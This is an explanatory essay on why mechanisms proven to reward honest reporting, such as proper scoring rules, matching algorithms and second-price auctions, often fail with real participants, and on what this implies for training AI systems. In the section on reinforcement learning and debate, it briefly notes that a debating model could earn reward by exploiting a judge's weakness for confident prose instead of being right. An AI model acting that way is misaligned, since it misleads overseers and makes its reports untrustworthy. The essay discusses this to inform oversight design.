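# Why mechanisms proven to reward honesty often fail in practice, and what this means for training AI systems to report truthfully

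## What does a proof that honesty pays guarantee?

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into outcomes or payments. In an auction, for example, bidders report what they would pay, and the rules determine who gets the object and at what price. Another example is a contest that pays weather forecasters according to how accurate their stated probabilities turn out to be. The people who run a mechanism need information that only the participants have, and participants may gain by misreporting it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which misreporting brings no gain. Since the 1990s, its practitioners have written rules for real markets. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes several, including those for auctioning radio spectrum, matching American medical graduates to their first jobs and assigning children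 to public schools.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when, under stated assumptions, reporting truthfully gives each participant the best expected result. It is strategy-proof when truthful reporting is a best choice whatever the others do. Strategy-proofness is the stronger property, because without it, honesty may be a participant's best choice only if the others are honest too.

Developers of AI systems face a version of the same problem, because a language model gives answers, statements of confidence and accounts of what it has done that people often cannot check. Several proposals for making these reports honest borrow from mechanism design and reward the model by a formula under which telling the truth scores best. How much to expect from these proposals depends on what a proof that the formula rewards honesty establishes.

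The textbook case is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth $40 to a bidder who is considering bidding $50. If the highest rival bid is $30, she wins and pays $30 whether she bids $40 or $50. If it is $60, she loses either way. The choice matters only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50. If it is $45, for example, bidding $50 means paying $45 for an object worth $40 to her. If she bids $30 instead, she may miss a chance to buy the object for $35. No bid ever does better than bidding $40, whatever the rivals do, so the auction is strategy-proof.

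### The quadratic scoring rule

When a mechanism asks for beliefs, the participant reports a probability, and a formula called a scoring rule scores it against what happens. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The oldest example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and q is the reported probability, the reporter's loss is (x − q)².

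Suppose the reporter believes that the event has probability p. With probability p the loss will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. It does not contain q, so no report can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the truth is the unique best report. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, reach the same result by setting the derivative to zero. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance expects to lose 0.21 by saying so, 0.22 by saying 80 per cent and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

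Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the loss is the distance between report and outcome, not squared. The expected loss is then p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best report is at one end of the scale. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not minimises their expected loss by calling it certain. The same forecaster now expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70 per cent but only 0.30 by reporting 100 per cent.

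Under the quadratic rule, an honest report has the lowest expected loss, but a small misreport is barely worse. On a scale where the worst possible loss is 1, a misreport of 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.01, and a misreport of 0.2 raises it by 0.04. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) illustrate this with a laboratory experiment in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. Participants state the probability that a hidden urn is red rather than blue, and their score determines their chance of winning $8. Economists call this version of the quadratic rule, which pays in chances of a fixed prize, the binarized scoring rule. The last column below gives the overall chance of winning for someone who believes that red has probability 0.8.

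| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Lowering the report from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents, but raises the chance of winning in the unlucky case from 36 to 51 per cent.

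Changing the formula does not remove the difficulty. Under any smooth rule, the expected payment changes little near the best report, and the designer can only choose how little and for which beliefs. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, prove that any other proper rule with the same range of payments has weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around some belief. The comparison does not cover the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, because its losses have no limit. Someone who gives an event zero probability loses an infinite amount if it happens. An experimenter has to cap that loss, and the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

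### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra is correct, but it describes an idealised reporter. It applies to a real one only to the extent that six conditions hold. Later sections test these conditions, first on people and then on AI systems.

1. The reporter has a belief, and forming it costs nothing. The derivation starts with p already in place. Imagine a forecaster who begins at 0.5 and could learn, by an afternoon's work, whether the real chance is 0.3 or 0.7. The work would cut the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.21. If the afternoon is worth more to the forecaster than 0.04 on the score, the best course is to stay ignorant and say 0.5, which is perfectly honest and of no use to anyone.

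2. The reporter finds the best report. Early theorists, as Li explains, treated mechanisms as metaphors for ordinary trade, so it did not matter whether anybody recognised the incentives. It began to matter when economists wrote rules that real people had to follow, some of them only once in their lives. Participants who cannot follow the proof have to trust whoever vouches for it, and that trust can be a mistake. The medical matching programme once told applicants that its procedure made honesty optimal, and Google made a similar claim about its early advertising auctions. Both were wrong, in Li's view through honest error.

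3. The reporter cares only about the expected payoff. In the standard proofs, Schlag and colleagues note, the reporter is risk neutral, which means indifferent between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10. A risk-averse person paid in money under the quadratic rule does better to shade towards 0.5, because a middling report narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Payment in chances of a fixed prize removes this motive in theory, since anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest chance of it. It does nothing about a wish to look modest or to please the experimenter.

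4. The report has no other consequence. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that brings it down, and then the outcome depends on the report. A less obvious case arises when the belief concerns the reporter's own choice, the problem that Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, analyse. Let a quiz-taker pick an answer and then state the probability that it is right, with the quadratic rule applied to that probability. Someone torn between two answers expects to lose 0.25 on the second task. By picking an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero, the same person loses nothing, and if the quiz itself pays little this is the better plan. Pęski and Stewart work out for which questions an experimenter can pay for the belief without distorting the choice. Prizes do damage of another kind. In a contest that rewards only the top forecaster, a report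 also decides who ranks first, and Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that this encourages big risks in place of true beliefs.

5. The scorer records the outcome correctly. Suppose the scorer gets one outcome in ten backwards, at random. A reporter who is 90 per cent sure of an event then does best to say 82 per cent, because that is the chance that the record will show the event. In general a proper rule draws out the reporter's belief about what the scorer will write down. That is the same as a belief about the world only when the scorer is reliable.

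6. The loss from misreporting is large enough to matter. Raising the stakes is the obvious remedy, but with people it can make the distortion from risk aversion worse. Schlag and colleagues cite an experiment by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich in which reports under the quadratic rule were less biased when the payments were small.

### Behavioural incentive compatibility

Experiments must test whether real participants meet these conditions. Danz and colleagues therefore argue for a further standard, behavioural incentive compatibility, under which a mechanism's incentives must lead real participants towards the truth. They propose two requirements, which they regard as weak. First, telling participants exactly what the incentives are should increase truthful reporting. Second, when participants choose among the bare incentives, most should choose the one that is best in theory. A mechanism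 could meet both requirements and still collect many false reports, so failing either one is a serious flaw.

A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), sorts the many existing experiments into indirect and direct tests. An indirect test examines behaviour inside the mechanism. Because nobody can observe a true belief, experimenters usually supply one. For example, they tell participants that the red urn has an 80 per cent chance and see whether they report 80 per cent.

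To test directly how participants respond to the incentives, the experimenter drops the question about beliefs. She shows participants the two middle columns of the table above, tells them that red has an 80 per cent chance and lets them choose a row. If the theory describes their behaviour correctly, they choose the row with 96 and 36 per cent.

The direct test shows more clearly where a failure comes from. A participant who reports 70 per cent inside the mechanism may have misread the question, doubted the announced chance or been careless with the slider. Someone who picks the row with 91 and 51 per cent in the direct test has only chosen the gamble that looks better to them. Taste or bad arithmetic may explain the choice, but either way the incentives do not affect that person as the proof assumes. The review concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally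 incentive compatible and that their incentives discourage truth-telling, a claim the next section examines.

Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, uses the phrase differently, for a method of forecasting behaviour that models people's mistakes, such as shoppers' neglect of sales tax, as well as their interests. That method has no bearing on whether a given mechanism draws out the truth.

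### Reinforcement learning and debate

A language model is a large neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Its developers first fit it to an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, they then have it answer many prompts, often several times each, and a program or a judge gives each answer a numerical score, the training reward. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. This procedure doesn't require the model to know the scoring formula or to want a high score. (A developer can also describe a scoring rule to a finished model in a prompt, which puts the model in roughly the same position as a human participant.) For training, then, a proof of incentive compatibility identifies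 the pattern of reports that would earn the most reward on average, but doesn't establish that training will produce that pattern. The flatness of the quadratic rule also matters. If a model states 0.7 and that is the right probability, its penalty is 0.09 when its answer is correct and 0.49 when it is wrong, a difference of 0.40 due to luck alone, while stating 0.8 instead would raise its expected penalty by only 0.01. Over a great many answers, an algorithm can pick up a difference too small for a person to bother about, but doing so may take a long time.

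Debate is an oversight method for questions that a judge cannot settle alone. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question, such as whether a long program contains a security flaw, and argue in turns before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Each can point out the other's errors. The judge picks a winner, and if developers use the debate for training, the winner gets the reward. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that arguing for the truth becomes the winning strategy, and researchers have developed theory on when this holds. In this mechanism, the reports are arguments and the outcome is the judge's verdict. A weather forecast can be checked against whether it rained, but a debate is scored only by the judge's decision. A debater can therefore earn as much reward by exploiting a judge's weakness for confident prose as by being right.

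## Do people report beliefs truthfully under a proper scoring rule?

When experimenters paid participants money under the quadratic rule, reports tended to shift towards 50 per cent, which economists attributed to risk aversion. If that explanation is right, people should report honestly under a rule that makes attitudes to risk irrelevant.

### The binarized scoring rule

Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed such a rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. It keeps the quadratic penalty but pays in chances of winning a prize. Once the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. Suppose the prize is $8 and she reports a 0.8 chance that an urn is red. If it is red, her squared error is 0.04, so she wins 96 per cent of the time. If it is blue, her squared error is 0.64, so she wins 36 per cent of the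 time. If she also believes the chance of red is 0.8, her overall chance of winning is 84 per cent, as in the earlier table, compared with 83 per cent if she had reported 0.7.

She gets either $8 or nothing. If u(x) is the value she places on having x dollars and P is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is u(0) + [u(8) − u(0)] × P. The bracketed term is a fixed positive number however much she dislikes risk, so she does best by making P as large as possible, and an honest report does that.

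In early tests, Hossain and Okui found that reports came closer to the true probability under their rule than under the quadratic rule paid in money. Their participants had faced both rules, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same ranking when separate groups faced each one. The new rule soon became the preferred choice for experiments that ask about beliefs. But people can still misreport often under a rule that works better than the one before it.

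The proof also keeps the demanding assumption that people reduce compound lotteries. This means that the participant must combine her belief about the urn with the stated chances of winning to see that 84 beats 83. Healy shows that the assumption is unavoidable, because anyone who violates it would do better to misreport under some rescaled version of the rule. He reports that experiments on whether people meet it are mostly discouraging, though early tests of scoring rules looked like an exception.

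### The Pittsburgh experiment

Danz and colleagues tested the rule on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the students saw a red urn and a blue urn, each holding five balls, and learned the chance that the computer had selected the red one, for example three in ten. They moved a slider to state that same chance, then made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

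The versions differed in what students could see about their pay. The full-information version showed the chance of winning for each urn at every position of the slider. The calculator version added a tool that combined these two chances into one. The no-numbers version left out every figure except the $8 prize. In every version, the same rule determined payment, and the instructions stated that the most accurate guess gave the largest chance of winning.

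The table gives the share of first guesses that differed from the announced chance. The last two columns break down the misreports in the column before them, except for a few that fell on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

| Version | All rounds | Announced chance 50% | Other announced chances | Shifted towards 50% | Shifted towards the nearer end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
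| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Students who were shown exactly how the incentives rewarded honesty reported less honestly than students who were given no numbers about the incentives. When the announced chance was not 50 per cent, they misreported it more than half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the other group. Few of these misreports were slips of the slider. They were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and the pattern holds even if errors of up to five points count as correct. Only 15 per cent of the students with full information gave the right answer in every round, compared with 50 per cent of those without the numbers.

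When the announced chance was not 50 per cent, the two groups' rates of misreporting differed by 32.5 percentage points, and misreports towards the middle account for 22.5 of those points. At 50 per cent, where the cautious answer is also the honest one, the numbers made almost no difference. Within the full-information group alone, errors towards the middle outnumbered errors away from it, but the difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.058). The evidence for a pull towards the middle therefore comes mainly from the comparison between groups, which is much clearer.

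Some students explained their reports afterwards. One, who claimed to be risk averse, mostly stayed near 50 per cent because that paid $8 three times in four whichever urn came up. This student gave up some chance of winning to avoid depending on the urn. Another thought that the same strategy was "my best chance of making the most money", but that was an arithmetic mistake, since an honest report of 80 per cent wins 84 times in 100. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. This agrees with the theory of the binarized rule, but it means that risk aversion, the traditional explanation, does not account for the pull towards 50 per cent.

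The temptation to report a less extreme belief grows as beliefs become more certain. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of red and reports 89 per cent raises her chance of winning if the colour is not red from 2 to 21 per cent, and lowers her chance if it is red by just over one percentage point. That seems attractive to a person who looks at the two chances separately. Consistent with this, Danz and colleagues found a stronger pull towards the middle at announced chances of 20 and 80 per cent than at 30 and 70.

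The researchers use subtraction to estimate how much each cause contributes to misreporting. At announced chances other than 50 per cent, the no-numbers group misreported 38 per cent as often as the full-information group, a share they attribute to the task itself. The calculator removed a further 25 per cent, which they attribute to difficulty combining chances. They attribute the remaining 37 per cent to other features of the incentives, such as the appeal of a safer gamble. This split is rough because the calculator's effect was not statistically significant across all rounds, and it mainly helped students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. Some of the remaining 37 per cent may therefore come from arithmetic errors that the calculator did not prevent.

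### Feedback, a verbal rule and a bare choice

Another 60 students started without numbers, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned, given the urn the computer had selected. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. They began like the no-numbers group and moved towards the full-information group, which supports the claim that the numbers themselves cause misreporting.

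It is weaker evidence for a pull to the centre, although Danz and colleagues present it as evidence of one. At announced chances other than 50 per cent, misreports towards the centre rose from 3.1 to 8.7 per cent, but misreports towards the nearer end of the scale rose more, from 15.4 to 27.5 per cent. One possible reason is that this feedback showed students their chance of winning the prize only for the urn that had come up. A student who had reported an 80 per cent chance of a red urn, and then saw one come up, learned that she had a 96 per cent chance of winning and could guess that a higher report would have improved it.

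Another group read how the computer awarded the prize but did not see the resulting chances. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the student wins when her report is above the smaller number, and if it is blue, she wins when her report is below the larger one. A report of q exceeds the smaller number with probability 1 − (1 − q)² and falls below the larger with probability 1 − q², so this procedure is exactly the binarized rule. This group misreported 24.5 per cent of the time, less often than students who were shown the chances and about as often as those who had seen no description. A mathematically inclined student could have worked out the incentives from the description, but probably few did.

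Danz and colleagues also ran the direct test, in which participants choose among the gambles with no mention of beliefs or honesty. They offered 162 participants the 11 pairs of chances that the rule generates for reports from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and told them the red gamble had a 20 or 30 per cent chance of counting. When the chance was 20 per cent, 50.6 per cent of participants chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one and 19.8 per cent chose a more extreme pair, so at most three in ten chose the best. When it was 30 per cent, the shares were 38.3 and 18.5 per cent. The binarized rule thus fails both requirements for behavioural incentive compatibility.

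### A distorted finding about gender

Misreported beliefs matter most when researchers use them to explain something else. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund reported that men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the gap. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 147 students. The students added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer, then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer, and then under whichever of the two schemes they preferred. At the end, they estimated how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in the tournament, for a chance to win $4 under the binarized rule. Only half of them saw the numbers behind the rule.

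Without the numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did, and controlling for confidence cut the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 to 15 points. With the numbers, the confidence gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and controlling for confidence did not shrink the entry gap (36 points before, 38 after). A researcher who had run only the version with the numbers would have concluded that confidence did not contribute to the entry gap.

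A simple model explains why. If a share α of participants report a central value whatever they believe, the average difference between two groups' reports shrinks to (1 − α) times the true difference in their beliefs. Men's beliefs were further from the centre, so reporting a central value changed their average more. Confidence measured this way also explains less of the difference in behaviour, and the unexplained part looks like a difference in taste for competition.

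These samples are small, however. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, and given the standard errors that Danz and colleagues report (5 and 6 points), a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The better reason to trust the no-numbers version is that its result agrees with the original study and with a later one of 263 participants, both of which used a much simpler question that asked participants which rank they thought they had.

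### Has anyone reproduced the result?

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull to the centre and found that it held under a range of alternative analyses. They used the original data, so their report rules out mistakes in the analysis but doesn't test how other people would behave. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a study in which new participants would predict outcomes of the British national lottery with or without the numbers behind the rule. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

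Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, from Ohio State University, provides the most substantial conflicting evidence. Students answered questions alone and in pairs that had to agree on a report through a chat window. The chats give evidence of what people believe and whether they intend to report something else. When 12 of 20 marbles in a jar were red, 96.6 per cent of individuals who were shown the binarized rule's numbers correctly reported 60 per cent. For a fair coin, 84.8 per cent answered correctly. Without the numbers, the figures were 92.1 and 93.7 per cent, so hiding them brought no consistent benefit.

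But the answers to these easy questions were 60 and 50 per cent, at or near the centre of the scale. In Pittsburgh, seeing the numbers made no difference at 50 per cent either. It distorted reports at 20, 30, 70 and 80 per cent, where the safe report is further from the honest one. The Ohio results are good evidence that most people can follow the binarized rule without getting confused about an easy question, but weak evidence against the pull to the centre.

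The chats suggest that some students experimented with the numbers. In 18 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, students discussed which report would raise the displayed chances, departed from a belief they had stated, or both. This happened in only 5 of 61 pairs under an alternative method, the price list. Healy and Kagel attribute most errors to confusion, and much of the experimenting was on questions where students had little idea of the answer. Experimenting could also move reports away from the centre. One pair, asked about other students' knowledge of Australia's capital, started from 90 per cent and settled on 100 because the calculator seemed to show a higher chance there.

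Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen design explains much of the disagreement. Pittsburgh students placed a cursor on a slider while the chances changed beneath it, whereas Ohio students typed a number. Healy reports a follow-up with about 100 American adults per version, in which 86 per cent passed a comprehension test when the decision screen showed the binarized rule's numbers, 95 per cent when the details appeared only in the instructions, and 98 per cent when participants saw no details. Healy and Kagel ask readers not to conclude that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, since they changed the participants, the wording and the screen all at once.

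Other work suggests that the way a question is presented affects reports whatever the payment rule. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) finds that reports shift with an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, even when the payment rule is behaviourally incentive compatible. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a pull towards the middle of the scale that they could not trace to faulty incentives or hedging. Such a default cannot by itself explain the Pittsburgh result, because the no-numbers group used the same slider and showed no such pull. But it could lead people who are unsettled by the numbers to choose the middle.

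### Do other payment methods work better?

The main alternative is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method, which does not require the participant to combine probabilities. She reports a probability q for the event, and a computer draws a number r between 0 and 1. If r is at most q, she receives a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. If r is larger, she receives a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r.

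If she believes the event has a 0.8 chance but reports 0.7, her misreport matters only when r falls between 0.7 and 0.8. She then gets a lottery with a chance of winning between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of a bet she thinks has a 0.8 chance. As in a second-price auction, no draw makes the misreport profitable. The price list that Healy and Kagel tested presents the same method as a table of choices between the bet and a lottery, with one row for each possible lottery. The row where the participant switches from the bet to the lottery reveals her belief.

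BDM asks for less reasoning than the binarized rule, but it also gives people less incentive to report truthfully. In the example, r lands between p and q one time in ten, and the misreport then lowers the chance of winning by an average of 5 percentage points, so the overall loss is half a percentage point. In general the loss is (q − p)²/2, half the loss under the binarized rule.

BDM has not clearly solved the problem in practice. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, repeated the Pittsburgh comparison for BDM with 99 online participants and nine announced chances from 10 to 90 per cent. Participants who saw the full incentives misreported more often than those who saw no details. The increase came from participants who failed at least one of four questions about the incentives, who were 23 percentage points more likely to misreport than the no-details group. Those who passed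 all four were about as honest as that group. This does not prove that misunderstanding caused the misreports, because people who fail such questions may be less careful in general, and Sun could not identify who in the no-details group would have failed them.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compares participants using the binarized rule or BDM with others who stated their beliefs without accuracy payments, a comparison the Pittsburgh study lacks. Both incentivised methods took more time and effort and produced larger errors than asking without accuracy payments, and the increase in errors was greater under the binarized rule. Participants who were good with probabilities did better under BDM but not under the binarized rule, so how well a method works may depend on who takes part.

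### Does this mean that incentives are useless?

The no-numbers result from Pittsburgh cannot show why students reported honestly, because every group in that experiment earned money under the binarized rule. Students who saw no numbers still knew they had $8 at stake, and the instructions said that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning. They could ask for the exact payment rule at the end, but only one of the 60 did. The prize and the assurance together may have made them honest, or they may have been honest anyway. An experimenter would need to vary the payment and the assurance separately to distinguish these explanations.

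Healy and Kagel paid 60 students by a linear rule, which uses the unsquared distance between report and outcome and so rewards lying. Someone who believes the chance is 60 per cent wins 52 per cent of the time by saying so and 60 per cent of the time by reporting 100 per cent. The students could see the numbers, but nobody told them which report was best. Even so, 89.8 per cent of individuals and every pair truthfully reported 60 per cent for a jar of marbles. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying. If so, much of the honesty under a proper rule may come from that dislike rather than from the rule.

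That honesty may not last if people have time to learn to exploit a bad incentive. In an experiment by Robert Nelson and David Bessler that Healy summarises, participants under a linear rule at first reported much like those under a proper rule, and diverged only in later rounds. An experimenter therefore has more reason to use a proper rule when asking the same people many times.

Defenders of payment also point out that unpaid answers have faults. Healy and Kagel say these answers are noisier and more often defaults such as 50 per cent. In Healy's survey of the literature, one experiment found that reports were more scattered without incentives, while another found that the quadratic rule did no better than a flat fee.

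Repeating a number shown on a screen is also an odd test of payment, because it takes no effort and payment might help by making people think about harder questions. Danz and colleagues looked for this effect in the two later guesses of each round, where students had to update the announced chance after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Seeing the numbers did not help there either. A third of the full-information group's guesses were more than 15 percentage points from the right answer, compared with about a quarter of the no-numbers group's. The Ohio evidence was mixed. On a question that required updating from one draw, 73 per cent of pairs without numbers answered incorrectly, against 60 per cent under the binarized rule and 54 per cent with the price list. On a question about the average result of a spinner, the pairs without numbers did best. Only 31 pairs worked without numbers, which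 is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Paying participants may therefore be worthwhile even when showing them the exact terms does harm, and the two sides give similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel would use the price list, explain it only in the instructions and tell participants that honesty maximises their expected earnings. Danz and colleagues found that a verbal description did little harm, but they are uneasy about relying on it. Incentives are supposed to draw people towards the truth, but a scheme that works best when people cannot see the incentives depends on participants trusting the experimenter.

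They would rather ask less precise questions, with a sharper difference in pay between right and wrong answers. If a theory predicts that someone will act differently once she thinks an event is more than 30 per cent likely, the experimenter can simply ask whether her belief is above or below 30 per cent. In the original gender study, participants gave a single rank and earned $1 if it was correct. Such questions miss most of the detail in a person's beliefs, but they offer no cautious middle answer.

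## Do people report truthfully in matching systems and auctions?

A scoring rule makes honesty best only on average, and participants have to weigh probabilities to see this. Participants in a strategy-proof mechanism have less to work out, because no other report ever does better than the truth. Some of these mechanisms also determine outcomes that matter far more than an $8 prize, such as where a doctor trains. If small stakes and hard arithmetic fully explained misreporting, it should be rare in these mechanisms.

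### Deferred acceptance

Many school systems, universities and hospitals fill their places using deferred acceptance, a procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants and programmes rank each other, and a computer uses the rankings to match them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply to three programmes with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
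| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | South | East |
| Cara | South | North | East |
| North | Cara | Ana | Ben |
| South | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| East | Ana | Ben | Cara |

1. All three apply to their first choice. North provisionally keeps Ana and rejects Ben. South provisionally keeps Cara.
2. Ben applies to South, which prefers him to Cara and rejects her.
3. Cara applies to North, which prefers her to Ana and rejects Ana.
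4. Ana applies to South, which prefers Ben and rejects her. She then applies to East, which has a free place.

The provisional places now become final, with Cara at North, Ben at South and Ana at East.

Ranking South first would not have helped Ana, because South would have rejected her in favour of Cara. Ben applied to South a round late and still got the place, because acceptances were provisional. Under an older procedure, the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final immediately. Cara would have secured South in the first round and Ben would have ended up at East, so he would have gained by pretending that South was his favourite.

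Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022) give a short version of the general argument in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*. With everyone else's lists held fixed, a programme is attainable for an applicant if she would get it by ranking it first. Her own list does not affect which programmes are attainable. The procedure gives her the attainable programme she ranked highest, so a truthful list gets her the best programme she could have had. South and East are attainable for Ben, but North is not. He loses nothing by ranking North first, but if he ranked East above South, he would get East instead of South.

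### Israeli applicants who ranked funding last

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell whether an applicant's ranking is truthful, because they don't know what the applicant wants. Israeli psychology departments provided an exception in 2014, when they adopted deferred acceptance for graduate admissions. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. An applicant could, for example, rank programme A with funding above programme B, but B above A without funding.

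Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (final version published in 2021 as *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures*), looked for applicants who listed the unfunded version of a place but ranked the funded version below it or left it out. Such a list is almost certainly a misreport, because the scholarships carried prestige, came with no conditions and, for master's students, were worth about $2,000 to $23,000 a year. Applicants knew that neither the programmes nor other applicants would see their lists, so they could not impress anyone by declining money. Every email from the matching system told them that a false ranking could only hurt them, and an on-screen warning appeared if they listed only one version of a place.

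Of the 704 lists that included the unfunded version of a place also offered with funding, 137 (19.5 per cent) misreported by leaving out the funded version or ranking it below the unfunded one, in roughly equal numbers. A principled objection to scholarships does not explain all of these, because 24 of the 289 lists with more than one such programme put the funded place first for one programme but not for another.

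The true rate of misreporting was probably higher, because this method cannot detect applicants who misstate which of two programmes they prefer. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, 59 of 292 applicants said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than their true preference. Only 18 of those 59 had submitted a list with the detectable error.

Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely as the others to make the error, which limited the damage. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 10 of 130 misreporting applicants lost a scholarship as a result, depending on how high they would otherwise have ranked the funded place.

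### American medical students

The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns graduating American medical students to hospital training posts, uses a modified form of deferred acceptance. Simulations by Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson suggest that almost every student still does best by ranking posts truthfully. When Rees-Jones surveyed 579 students about the lists they had submitted, 17 per cent said their list did not reflect their true preferences, but only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons. Others mentioned their families or where they wanted to live, which may be part of their preferences.

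Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) removed that ambiguity in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* by paying students to play a small version of the match. They recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools in 2017, just after the students had submitted their real lists. Each student competed with 49 simulated students for places at five imaginary hospitals, which paid $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. An unmatched student received $5. They told students that the task used the residency match's standard algorithm. Every student had some chance at every hospital, so any list that did not rank all five from highest to lowest payment reduced expected earnings.

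Even so, 399 students (23.3 per cent) submitted such a list. Most of them put the hospitals in the wrong order, and about a third left out at least one. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the truthful students, though misreporting did not cause the whole difference. The experimenters gave each student a random test score that affected how the hospitals ranked them, and students with low scores earned less and misreported more.

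Because the scores were random, their effect shows that a weak position itself leads people to misreport. Students who did better on the medical school admission test or a reasoning puzzle were more often truthful, even after the researchers accounted for the random score. Overconfident students were also more often truthful, perhaps because they overestimated their position. Women misreported 8 percentage points more often than men. Distrust of the organisers cannot explain much of the misreporting, since 97 per cent of students trusted them to run the algorithm honestly.

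The task was artificial, but students who admitted misreporting in the real residency match misreported in the experiment 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for other students.

In an earlier laboratory experiment by Li, 72 participants played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, participants learned their random priority score and then ranked four cash prizes worth up to $1.25. A computer went through the group in order of priority and gave each person the remaining prize they had ranked highest. Participants misreported in 29 per cent of cases, which cost them 21 cents on average, compared with average earnings of 64 cents a round. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimate that the same participant was 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with the lowest score than with the highest.

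These studies may also overstate how many people understand the mechanism, because someone with no strategy would also rank things in order of preference. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested this with students at Waseda University in Tokyo. They changed a few words in the instructions for deferred acceptance so that the computer applied to the lowest-ranked school first, which made it best to submit the true order reversed. In the ordinary version, 68 per cent of students submitted the best list. In the reversed version, only 16 per cent did, while 31 per cent still ranked the schools in their true order. Much of the honesty in the ordinary version therefore came from habit, just as most people in Ohio reported honestly under a scoring rule that rewarded lying.

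### Overbidding in second-price auctions

In an auction experiment, the researcher can set an object's value to each bidder by promising to buy it back at a stated price. A bidder promised $60 should bid $60 in a second-price auction. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that people tended to bid more. Hassidim and colleagues cite this result as an early sign that misreporting also occurs outside matching systems. Kagel and Levin reported in 1993 that most bids in their second-price auctions exceeded the bidder's value and few fell below it. Experienced bidders still overbid.

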